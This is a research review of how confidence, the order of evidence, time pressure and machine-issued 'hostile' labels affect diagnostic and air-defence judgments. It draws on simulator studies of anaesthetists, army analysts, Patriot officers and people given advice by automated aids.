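In a simulated operating theatre, each resident took over care of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed and was not getting enough air. Several explanations were plausible, but the evidence contradicted all except a partial blockage of her breathing tube by mucus. Treating anything else brought no lasting improvement, and her oxygen level was slowly falling.

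Two residents stalled, doing little because they could not find an explanation plausible enough to act on. Others fixated, mostly repeating one treatment and reading the results as support for their first diagnosis. A third group, whom Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonds, thought of many diagnoses but carried out few or none of the tests and treatments for each, so they could not tell which was right. The residents who adapted worked through the standard steps for one diagnosis, used the results to judge it, and moved on to another if it failed.

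In the model, the doctor starts with a leading diagnosis and works through the steps that go with it, and each step reveals more evidence about whether that diagnosis is correct. Meanwhile an alternative gains plausibility, though more slowly if the doctor is confident in the leading diagnosis. When the alternative becomes more plausible than the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts a new set of steps. Gathering evidence is the slowest process, with a time constant of eight minutes, compared with four for developing an alternative and two for updating a belief.

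Confidence also reduces the attention that the doctor pays to evidence. If P is the plausibility of the leading diagnosis, from 0 to 1, the weight on the evidence is

w = (1 − P)^k

where k measures how strongly confidence shuts evidence out. If the evidence by itself would justify a plausibility of C, the doctor's belief moves towards w × C + (1 − w). Suppose that a doctor holds a wrong diagnosis with a plausibility of 0.8, and that the tests so far justify only 0.25:

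| k | Weight on the evidence | Belief moves from 0.80 towards | Behaviour in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.85 | Fixates on the first diagnosis |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | Drops three wrong diagnoses and keeps the right one |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.41 | Drops the right diagnosis as well |

With k at 1, contrary evidence makes the doctor more confident. This would happen with any numbers, because the formula then reduces to P + C × (1 − P), which can never be less than P, so no amount of testing can lower the doctor's confidence. The equation describes fixation well but does not explain why some people are so closed to evidence and others are not.

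With k at 0.15, the doctor pays close attention to evidence and still fails. She reaches the correct diagnosis, but before the tests can confirm it, an alternative she has not tested begins to look better. Morrison and colleagues conclude that "a little bit of fixation is essential" to keep someone on course until the results come in. Faster action can make up for a lack of confidence. This doctor keeps the correct diagnosis only if her time constant for working through the steps is less than about seven minutes.

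The researchers built the model to reproduce what Rudolph had seen, so its success is weak evidence that it is right. They also assumed that the fourth diagnosis is correct and all later ones are wrong, so a doctor who drops the fourth cannot return to it. They report similar results under other assumptions. The model leaves out colleagues, emotions and changes in the patient's condition.

A trusted "hostile" label from a machine would give the threat hypothesis a high plausibility from the start, which might delay recovery if the label is wrong. In the model's equations with k at 0.5, a doctor who initially gives a wrong diagnosis a plausibility of 0.5 abandons it after about four minutes, while one who starts at 0.9 takes about 11. These times apply to anaesthesia, not air defence, but the delay would have the same cause, because a more confident person gives less weight to early contrary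 evidence and is slower to develop an alternative. A high starting value is reasonable if the label is usually right, but it becomes a problem when recovering from a wrong label takes longer than the time available.

### Switching too readily

Rudolph's study cannot show what time pressure changed, because all the residents were treating a patient whose oxygen was falling. Morrison and colleagues propose that urgency, high stakes, slow information and many plausible explanations all make vagabonding more likely, especially among inexperienced people. Need-for-closure theory instead predicts more freezing under urgency. Nobody has tested the two predictions against each other in this setting, but the proposal fits Grootjen's overloaded participants, who switched too much, and the people in Laycock's experiments who learned too fast under threat.

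Pressure may also exaggerate a person's existing tendency. Catherwood (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, studied fire and rescue officers in simulated incidents. Some accepted too little of the information as true and tended to miss things, while others accepted too much and tended to raise false alarms. Catherwood suggests that these habits are likely to emerge under high pressure because stress encourages habitual responses. An average across such officers could show no effect of pressure even if pressure made most of them worse.

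A supervisor who was vagabonding would drop "airliner" because of a slight turn, drop "attacker" because of a slight climb, and reach the last minute without having sent a warning or waited for the response. In the operating theatre, the remedy is to act sooner, because treatments produce evidence. At sea, a radio warning or a change of course can also produce evidence, but firing is not a useful test because the aircraft may be destroyed by the time any evidence appears.

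During the Apollo 13 emergency, flight controllers wanted to shut a valve on one of the spacecraft's fuel cells, which would rule out using that cell again even if somebody found a way to restore the oxygen pressure. *Behind Human Error* recounts that flight director Glynn Lunney asked whether the pressure might be levelling off, asked again whether the controllers were sure, and had the support team polled one last time before he agreed. He later called this "stalling". He had accepted their explanation enough to prepare for the step, but he kept looking for evidence against it until he had to act.

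## Experiments with military officers on the order of evidence

Students, anaesthetists and pilots may hold on to a first answer for reasons that do not apply to people trained to judge an enemy. An experimenter can test officers directly by giving two groups the same tactical reports in opposite orders. Closure theory suggests that officers will give the early reports too much weight, at least under pressure. Army analysts held on to their first assessments, but officers who operate the Patriot missile system sometimes based their judgment on the latest report.

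### Army analysts who grew surer

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave US Army intelligence analysts a battlefield scenario and asked them to predict the enemy's avenue of approach. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the procedure. The analysts worked in pairs, chose the most likely of three avenues and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports and gave a new estimate after each batch. In every batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely avenues, three supported the other and nine were neutral. At the end, the analysts rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their preferred avenue, from −2 to +2.

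Overall, the reports supported the two main avenues equally, but the analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever avenue they had chosen first. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but gave it less weight than supporting reports. They often treated contrary reports as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception.

Some of the rise in confidence could be legitimate. An analyst who began with 50, 30 and 20 per cent on the three avenues, and then ruled out the third from the reports, could move to about 62 per cent on the first without favouring it more strongly relative to the second. That would not explain why the analysts gave more weight to the supporting reports.

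Tolcott and colleagues' result is closer to freezing than to a strict primacy effect, which they did not measure because they did not vary the order of the reports.

Cheikes and colleagues tried to replicate the result with a different problem. They emailed 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. Twelve of the participants had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of 9.5 years. Participants considered three possible causes: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. After each batch of 15 items, they divided 100 points among the three. The first 30 items favoured ramming and sabotage. Most of the contrary evidence in the last 30 counted against those two, so friction ranked first in the researchers' own scoring.

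On average, the participants did not come to favor friction. Among the 12 who only read the evidence, the average score for ramming rose from 38.3 after the first batch to 42.8 after the last, while friction fell from 30.2 to 28.5. The researchers call this weak evidence of anchoring because participants disagreed with the researchers' scoring and individuals varied widely, with one cutting friction by 42 points and another raising it by 40.

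Participants' ratings of new evidence showed a clearer pattern. The more points they had given an explanation, the more strongly they rated the next batch of evidence in its favour, with a correlation of 0.31. They disagreed about how strong the evidence was, but rarely about which side it supported. Participants counted an item for an explanation when the researchers had counted it against, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings.

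The correlation was 0.23 among people with analysis experience and 0.47 among those without it. Scoring every item of evidence against every explanation in a table reduced the correlation among the inexperienced but did not change it among the analysts.

This correlation does not prove that belief changed the ratings. A participant who trusts psychological evidence would rate both early and late reports on the gun captain's state of mind highly, producing the same pattern without any bias. The researchers also treated nine correlations from the same 24 people as 216 independent observations, which overstates the strength of the result.

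### Patriot officers and the same facts in two orders

Leonard Adelman and colleagues studied how the order of evidence affects judgment. Adelman and Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, studied officers who decide whether to fire on aircraft. Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick (1993) continued this work in *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment*.

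For a later experiment, the researchers used the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss in Texas. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) report that, under certain conditions, the order in which officers received the same information changed how they identified an aircraft and what action they took against it. Order can therefore affect whether an officer fires, which matters more than a shift on a rating scale.

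In the talk *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman says that the most recent information dominates unless officers can explain it away, in which case the earlier information does. He reports order effects both for officers working alone and for two-person teams.

Suppose an aircraft follows an agreed civilian route and then leaves it. If there is a thunderstorm ahead, the supervisor can attribute the turn to the weather and still believe the aircraft is harmless. In a clear sky, the turn has no innocent explanation, and the supervisor may forget that the aircraft had followed the route until then. An experiment would therefore show primacy if it used only the first case and recency if it used only the second.

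The supervisor's explanation of the turn may be right, but explaining a cue away is freezing if the supervisor would have accepted almost any explanation. The naval personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's studies who explained cues that did not fit may have been freezing, or they may have had good explanations.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 that predicts when people will give too much weight to early evidence and when to late evidence. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, in this model, people who give an estimate after every item start from their current belief and adjust it for the new item. The stronger their belief, the more the same piece of contrary evidence lowers it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call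 this a contrast or surprise effect, and add that supporting evidence raises a strong belief less than a weak one.

In a simple version, B is the belief that the aircraft is hostile, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the new cue, also from 0 to 1:

After a hostile cue, new B = B + s × (1 − B)

After a benign cue, new B = B − s × B

The full model also lets people differ in how sensitive they are to each kind of evidence. Suppose that the supervisor starts at 0.5, and that there are two cues of strength 0.5, a missing IFF reply and the signal of a civil weather radar:

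| Order | Start | After the first cue | After the second cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reply, then weather radar | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Weather radar, then missing reply | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

After seeing the same two cues in different orders, one supervisor leans towards "harmless" and the other towards "hostile". If each cue is three times as likely under the hypothesis it favours as under the other, the correct probability of "hostile" is 0.5 in both orders. Both supervisors judge the first cue correctly and then overreact to the second.

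In this version, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two cue strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two cues of strength 0.8 would leave a gap of 0.64. Recency should therefore be greatest when strong cues point in opposite directions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern, and the recency effect persisted after training designed to help participants understand the task. If both cues point the same way, the formula gives the same result in either order.

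A person who pays less attention as evidence accumulates will show a smaller recency effect or even a primacy effect. For example, if the second cue has only half its proper strength, the supervisor who saw the missing reply first ends at 0.56, and the one who saw the weather radar first ends at 0.44. At two-thirds strength, the overreaction and the inattention cancel out, and both end at 0.5. So a study can find no order effect even if people treat each cue incorrectly.

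The model also makes different predictions depending on when people give their judgment. Someone who judges only once, after a few simple items, is supposed to take the first as a starting point and make a single adjustment for the rest, usually too small. If the items are complicated, people have to digest them one at a time, so they update step by step even if nobody asks for an estimate until the end. In a long series, they become less responsive to each new item. For conflicting evidence, this gives the following predictions:

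| Series | Estimate after each item | One estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Primacy | Primacy |

If the model is right, supervisors are more likely to overreact to the latest cue when a display requires them to update a threat rating after every cue, and to the earliest cue when it requires only a single verdict on a few simple cues.

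### How far the model explains the clash

The length of the series may explain part of the disagreement. The army analysts read 45 reports and the people judging the Iowa explosion read 60 items. Under the model, early beliefs should dominate in series this long. Cheikes and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that experiments that found recency used very little evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn varied two critical items, and a 1997 study in the Patriot simulator had five.

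Doctors' judgments matched the prediction for short, complex cases. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family physicians read about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer. They judged a minor stroke-like attack, the alternative to a brain tumour, less likely if they read about the cancer last. The effect appeared in both more and less experienced physicians, and it occurred even when they gave only one estimate at the end.

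Practice with feedback does not seem to remove the effect either. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) describes three experiments in which participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two cues, route and identification. Although participants learned from many examples how well each cue predicted the answer, they still generally behaved as the model predicts.

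Information integration tasks with a few more cues have produced the opposite result. In the first experiment of *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, participants received seven cues about an enemy threat one after another and gave too much weight to the earliest. Seven is a short series, so this result fits the model only if the cues were simple and the participants in effect judged them all at the end.

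The Patriot research exposes a more serious gap in the model, which gives a cue the same strength wherever it comes in the series. Adelman's officers interpreted the same information differently depending on what came before it, so its strength changed with the order. To predict their judgments, a researcher would need to know which innocent or hostile explanations were available at each moment, and the formula has no term for these.

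On a ship, officers also control much of the order in which they see evidence. Liebhaber and Feher found that naval personnel checked cues in a fairly fixed sequence. Of the six cues that carried the most weight, they looked first at the aircraft's origin and IFF response and last at its radar emissions. In the researchers' model, the officer checks other cues only if one of these six is unexpected. The officers generally started with the cues they considered most important, so if those cues have the most influence, the reason may be good judgment rather than a primacy effect. But an officer following this sequence would still check a weather radar signal late, even if the aircraft had been transmitting it from the start.

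### Deadlines and the option of "unknown"

Closure theory mainly predicts a change in how people weigh evidence. A stronger need for closure should make them give early evidence more weight than they otherwise would, so the theory can be consistent with recency among officers. Officers who normally overreact to the latest cue might do so less under a tight deadline, and in the worked example, paying moderately less attention to the second cue would make their answers more accurate. A test would have to vary both the order of the evidence and the time available.

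These studies did not compare tight and loose deadlines. The people judging the Iowa explosion worked by email and took up to two hours. The Patriot simulators offered a much more realistic task, but Adelman and Bresnick report comparing only different sequences of information. The experiments therefore show how military personnel combine evidence, but they provide little evidence on whether a deadline makes them closed-minded.

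Naval simulations under TADMUS came closer to the pressure of a real encounter, but they varied workload and ambiguity, not the order of the evidence. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe pilot sessions with ten teams in which aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, ignored its warnings and eventually flew away. Of the 148 errors observers recorded, ten were delays in issuing standard warnings and only two were premature warnings. Only one team altered the ship's course to see whether the aircraft would follow, a maneuver that lets a team choose when to seek new evidence. Naval researchers have also seen crews keep their first threat assessment through a whole scenario, whatever they learned later, so crews can be slow to act and also resist changing their assessment.

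The tasks differed in how far they let people remain undecided. Tolcott's analysts had to name the most likely avenue, although they could attach low confidence to it. People judging the Iowa explosion could split their points almost evenly. The TADMUS scenarios had no correct final answer, and a crew could watch an aircraft leave without ever deciding what it had intended. A scale from 0 to 100 is good for detecting small shifts in belief, but it cannot show when a person stops treating the question as open, because someone who answers 70 may be about to fire or may be waiting for the next cue.

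If a supervisor updates after each cue and overreacts to the latest, a machine's false "hostile" label does more damage when it arrives late. The order studies raise this possibility, which closure theory tends to obscure. Suppose the label replaces the missing IFF reply in the worked example. A supervisor who sees the label before the weather-radar signal ends at 0.375, and one who sees it afterwards ends at 0.625. An early label would be more dangerous only if the supervisor discounted the later signal or explained it away.

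### When the latest evidence may be a trick

Giving extra weight to recent evidence can be correct. As *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration* points out, early information about a changing situation is more likely to be out of date. An aircraft's altitude four minutes ago is a poor guide to whether it is diving now, but the airfield it took off from remains just as informative.

Discounting recent evidence can also be correct, because an enemy may have planted it. In the earlier example of waiting for another cue, a weather-radar signal lowered the chance of hostility from 0.6 to 0.16 because few attackers would show it. If 40 per cent of attackers learned to imitate the signal, it would lower the chance only to 0.43. If 80 per cent did, the same share as among harmless aircraft, the signal would leave the chance at 0.6 and the supervisor should ignore it.

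An analyst who calls a contrary report deceptive is therefore not necessarily biased. But an enemy can plant early evidence as easily as late evidence, so supporting reports deserve the same suspicion. The army analysts grew surer of whichever avenue they had picked first. A pair that expected an attack from the north and a pair that expected one from the south would each have reason to distrust reports that favour the other avenue, but the same balanced set of reports cannot justify both pairs in growing more confident. An analyst with good grounds to expect an attack from the north may reasonably doubt a report of one from the south. If the analyst then becomes surer about the north because of that doubt, the original belief has been counted as evidence for itself.

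## Experiments on machine advice: what a first "hostile" label does

A supervisor who reads "hostile" on a screen may dismiss later evidence because it contradicts the label, much as the army analysts discounted reports that contradicted their own first choice. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how reliable the label was. Attackers are usually rare, so even an accurate system's "hostile" label is less likely to be correct than the system's accuracy suggests.

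### What the label is worth

Suppose that 2 per cent of the tracks near a ship are hostile, and that the ship's classifier labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of harmless ones "hostile". Out of 10,000 tracks, 200 are hostile, and 190 of those get the label, as do 490 of the 9,800 harmless tracks. So 190 of the 680 tracks with the label, or 28 per cent, are hostile. In a war zone where half of all tracks were hostile, the same label would be right 95 per cent of the time.

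Designers often accept false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a target. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of people searching sonar images for mines, that automatic target recognition systems use a low reporting threshold for this reason. A crew that doesn't know the threshold or how rare attackers are cannot judge how likely a "hostile" label is to be correct.

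Suppose the crew then picks up the weather-radar signal from the earlier example, which is eight times more likely to come from a harmless aircraft than from a hostile one. The odds of hostility after the label were 190 to 490. The signal divides those odds by eight, so the chance of hostility should fall from 28 per cent to about 5 per cent. A supervisor who lowers the estimate only to 20 per cent has anchored on the label, which means failing to adjust fully for the later evidence.

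But a supervisor's final estimate can also be too high without anchoring. Someone who forgets how rare attackers are may take the label to mean a 95 per cent chance of hostility, adjust correctly for the weather radar, and still finish at 70 per cent.

Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. The fast approach already led to the "hostile" label. If a supervisor also treats it as new evidence, five times likelier from an attacker than from a non-attacker, their estimate of the probability of an attacker will rise to 66 per cent before the weather-radar signal arrives.

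| Supervisor | Chance of hostility before the weather-radar signal | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the label and the signal correctly | 28% | 5% |
| Forgets that attackers are rare | 95% | 70% |
| Anchors on the label | 28% | 20% |
| Counts the radar evidence twice | 66% | 20% |

The supervisor who anchors and the one who double-counts reach the same final figure, so an experimenter who records only that figure cannot tell them apart.

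Multiplying the odds again is valid only if the new evidence could have turned out differently given what the classifier already used. If the radar has mixed up two aircraft and is showing the wrong speed, the classifier and the supervisor will both be using the wrong speed. A second classifier that uses the same radar has the same weakness. A supervisor who treated its "hostile" label as independent evidence would raise the probability of hostility from 28 to 88 per cent, when it might be right to raise it hardly at all. The weather-radar signal is more useful because a different receiver detects it, but it would add nothing if the classifier had already used it.

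### Three ways to present a label

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. Acting on a wrong output is an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission. Anchoring is narrower, and most experiments on machine advice could not detect it because of when participants received the advice.

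| When participants see the label | What the experiment can show |
|---|---|
| Before they examine the evidence | Anchoring, if other participants judge the same evidence without the label |
| After they have given their own judgment | Persuasion: how readily people give up their answer for the machine's |
| With nothing to check it against | Reliance: how much they trust the label by itself |

An experiment that presents only the label is also a useful baseline. If people who see only the label put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent, people who also see the weather-radar signal should put it at about 16 per cent. A higher answer would suggest anchoring, even though the initial 60 per cent was itself too high.

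### A wrong diagnosis that came first

The experiments that best reproduce the effect of an early label used a simulated space capsule rather than an aircraft. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to look after the capsule's life-support system. When an alarm signaled a fault, the students had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that displayed a diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. They could usually check the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, and the researchers had warned them to do so because the aid was not perfect.

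The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 43 per cent of the students using it followed. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so the students who followed it gave it too much weight.

Trusting the aid was generally reasonable, since it was correct about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided students. A supervisor has much more reason to check a "hostile" label that is correct 28 per cent of the time.

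Some of the aids only named the fault, while others also recommended a repair or carried it out once the student agreed. This made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues contrast this with a 2001 simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft and wrong advice did more harm if the aid also recommended what to do. If the same is true in air defence, a system that displays "engage" could be more misleading than one that displays "hostile".

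Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. To find out what students who followed the wrong diagnosis had noticed, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the diagnosis.

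This time 11 students followed the aid's diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of the four said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal when it had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

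If freezing means knowingly giving contrary evidence too little weight, it therefore explains only one of the 11 errors. Most of the others came from not looking at the evidence or not taking it in. The three students who remembered a normal reading may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, or may have filled a gap in their memory with the expected reading when the researchers asked. Either way, a supervisor's claim to have checked the altitude would be poor evidence that the altitude had influenced the decision.

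Students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Two of those 44 did so, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times just before the failure had no significant effect. After an early failure, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses before their stated trust recovered, and even then they kept checking almost everything. Most crews will never have seen their own system mislabel a friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003, so they are more like the students who were seeing their first failure.

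*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar tradeoff in a task closer to radar work, spotting aircraft on course to come too close to each other. People did better with an aid than without one when its advice was correct, and worse when it was wrong.

These experiments show that an early wrong answer can mislead people even when they have enough evidence in front of them to reject it. They did not compare tight and loose deadlines, and the students were in no danger.

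### Advice that came second

Most recent work on military advice asks people to decide before they see the advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had ten seconds for each picture, or seven in some of the harder trials. They then usually received a second opinion from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

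Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. This understates how persuasive the advice was. Because the advice was right at random half of the time, it would have agreed with a participant's answer in about half of all trials, and people have little reason to change an answer when the adviser agrees. Participants probably changed their answer in nearly half of the trials where the advice disagreed with them.

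People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder trials, but those trials could differ in the time allowed and in how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the increase cannot be attributed to the deadline alone. With AI advice, people who had got every practice picture right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more receptive to it. The predicted rate of switching rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI to 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

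Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18 per cent. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52, though the estimates adjust for this.

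The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing, while similar civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made many people more familiar with AI. Cadets are also not experienced air-defence officers, who may respond differently.

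Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and civilians in 45 per cent. These figures are doubtful. They are said to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the reported total of 516 trials is about how many there should have been if every trial in which the 236 cadets received AI advice on the easier pictures was counted. The total therefore probably includes many trials in which a cadet and the AI had already agreed on the right answer.

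A simulated drone task produced far more switching. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people a series of eight images. Each appeared for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

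When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 people in the second did so 67 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72 per cent overall before the robot's advice to 54 per cent in the trials where the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

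Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, because the robot's advice was random. But participants could not have known how bad the advice was. They received no feedback, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been right 80 per cent of the time, a participant who was right 65 per cent of the time should have deferred to it when they disagreed, because it would have been right in about 68 per cent of those cases. A robot that accurate would have disagreed with the participant in about five of the 12 trials. The random robot disagreed in about six, a difference too small to notice.

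Participants changed "enemy" to "civilian" more readily than the reverse. This fits the idea that most people want a particular answer, the one that means they do not have to kill. It does not suggest a general eagerness to accept a "hostile" label. However, nobody in the experiment was at risk from a missed enemy.

People seem to resist a machine more openly when it gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A supervisor might accept a classifier's identification of an aircraft but still refuse its advice to fire. Stated trust may not predict behavior, though. A study of military aviators found that trust questionnaires were not enough to predict how they used automation, but that a heavier workload made them comply with it more.

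### Aids for soldiers on the ground

Research on combat identification for infantry is older, and much of it concerns systems simpler than today's classifiers. One such system is a small version of an aircraft's IFF, in which a device on the rifle queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. As with aircraft, the lack of a reply does little to prove that the target is hostile.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment with 91 college students who looked for camouflaged soldiers in 226 slides of military terrain. Some had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Regardless of the aid's reliability, they were more likely to rely on it when they should not have (probability 0.27) than to ignore it when they should have used it (0.13). The students seem to have adjusted too little to how reliable the aid was.

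*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports an experiment in which twelve military police officers fired live rounds at friendly and enemy targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their view. The combat identification aid's reliability had no significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed, and using the aid did not slow them down noticeably. Trained soldiers may be harder to mislead, but with so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

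In another experiment, 24 people used a hand-held map that showed where friendly units had been ten seconds earlier. The delay did not significantly reduce hits on enemies, but participants fired on friendly units more often. They leaned strongly towards firing even when the experimenters had told them about the delay. The most likely reason is that they treated a position with no friendly marker as hostile, although a friendly unit could have moved there seconds earlier. An air-defence crew could make the same mistake with an aircraft that has not yet answered an IFF query.

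### What a deadline changes

Time pressure could make people follow a machine more because they want an answer, or because they have seen too little to form a good one themselves. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

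Participants changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look and 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. But people who have seen less make more mistakes, so they disagree with an accurate system more often. A rough calculation from the published accuracy figures suggests that participants changed their answer in about 45 per cent of disagreements after two seconds and 42 per cent after ten. Most of the extra switching therefore seems to have come from poorer first answers, with little sign of a stronger wish to agree with the machine.

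Participants' accuracy still fell when the system was wrong, by 44 per cent of its initial level after a two-second look and by 31 per cent after a ten-second look. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and there were only two such trials for each viewing time, so the result does not establish that time pressure made participants accept more of the system's errors.

Results from other tasks are mixed. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found in 2009 that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, while hurried people followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no such benefit when people had five seconds instead of ten to search an X-ray image with an aid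 that was right 85 per cent of the time. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes and shortened the time available towards the end of the mission. Planners used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

Fatigue may affect confidence more than accuracy. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats, sometimes with a system that marked possible targets. The markers did not improve detection when people were alert. As people tired, their performance with the markers did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired supervisor might therefore be no more likely to misidentify an aircraft, but harder to convince of the mistake.

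### Early labels seized, late labels resisted?

If closure theory is right, a deadline should make people more likely to follow a label if they haven't yet formed a view, and more likely to resist it if they have.

Two luggage-screening experiments come closest to testing this. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, while others had a highly reliable or a less reliable aid. The aid gave its advice before the inspection in the first experiment and after it in the second.

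When the advice came first, the shorter time made people's decisions worse whether or not they had an aid. If hurried people had simply seized the reliable aid's answer, it should have protected them. When the advice came second, the shorter time harmed only the decisions of people without an aid, so those with one seem to have used the late advice to make up for what they had missed. Both results go against the prediction. But the comparison is between two separate experiments, and an X-ray image does not change over time as a track does.

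Late advice meets some resistance. In the face-matching experiment, participants who answered "definitely" were right 74 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, the system was therefore right in about 81 per cent of cases. Yet participants who had said "definitely" and been wrong seem to have accepted the correct answer only about a quarter of the time, while those who had guessed accepted it about 70 per cent of the time.

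Holbrook and colleagues found a similar difference. In their first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for people who gave way. Kruglanski would expect this, since a hesitant guess has not yet crystallized into a firm belief. But people with no particular need for closure should also give way more often when they are unsure, because they are more likely to be wrong. Resistance to the robot supports closure theory only if it increases under a deadline, and in the face-matching experiment it apparently did not.

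On present evidence, the strength of a person's own view matters more than when the label arrives. Supervisors who have seen little, or remember it badly, will still find a late label persuasive. Showing the label early can make them look less carefully at everything else, and a deadline might make this worse.

A direct test would show people the same label either before or after the same evidence, under both a tight and a loose deadline, and then give them an independent cue that contradicts the label. None of these experiments did this, and few measured participants' need for closure.

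### Remedies and the time they take

Having the supervisor judge the aircraft before seeing the label keeps the label from influencing how carefully they look. The luggage experiments support this approach, but the drone and face-matching experiments show that people who judge first can still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. If the first judgement takes a minute, it uses one of the five minutes in the earlier example, and the aircraft comes seven nautical miles closer. It also delays a warning that may be correct.

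The main benefit of having an operator judge an aircraft before seeing the classifier's label may be a second opinion that does not depend on the label. Suppose that such an operator says "hostile" for 80 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of harmless aircraft, and makes mistakes independently of the classifier. If an aircraft labelled "hostile" has a 28 per cent chance of being an attacker, that chance rises to 61 per cent when the operator also says "hostile" and falls to 9 per cent when the operator says "harmless". An operator who saw the label first and merely repeated it would leave the chance at 28 per cent.

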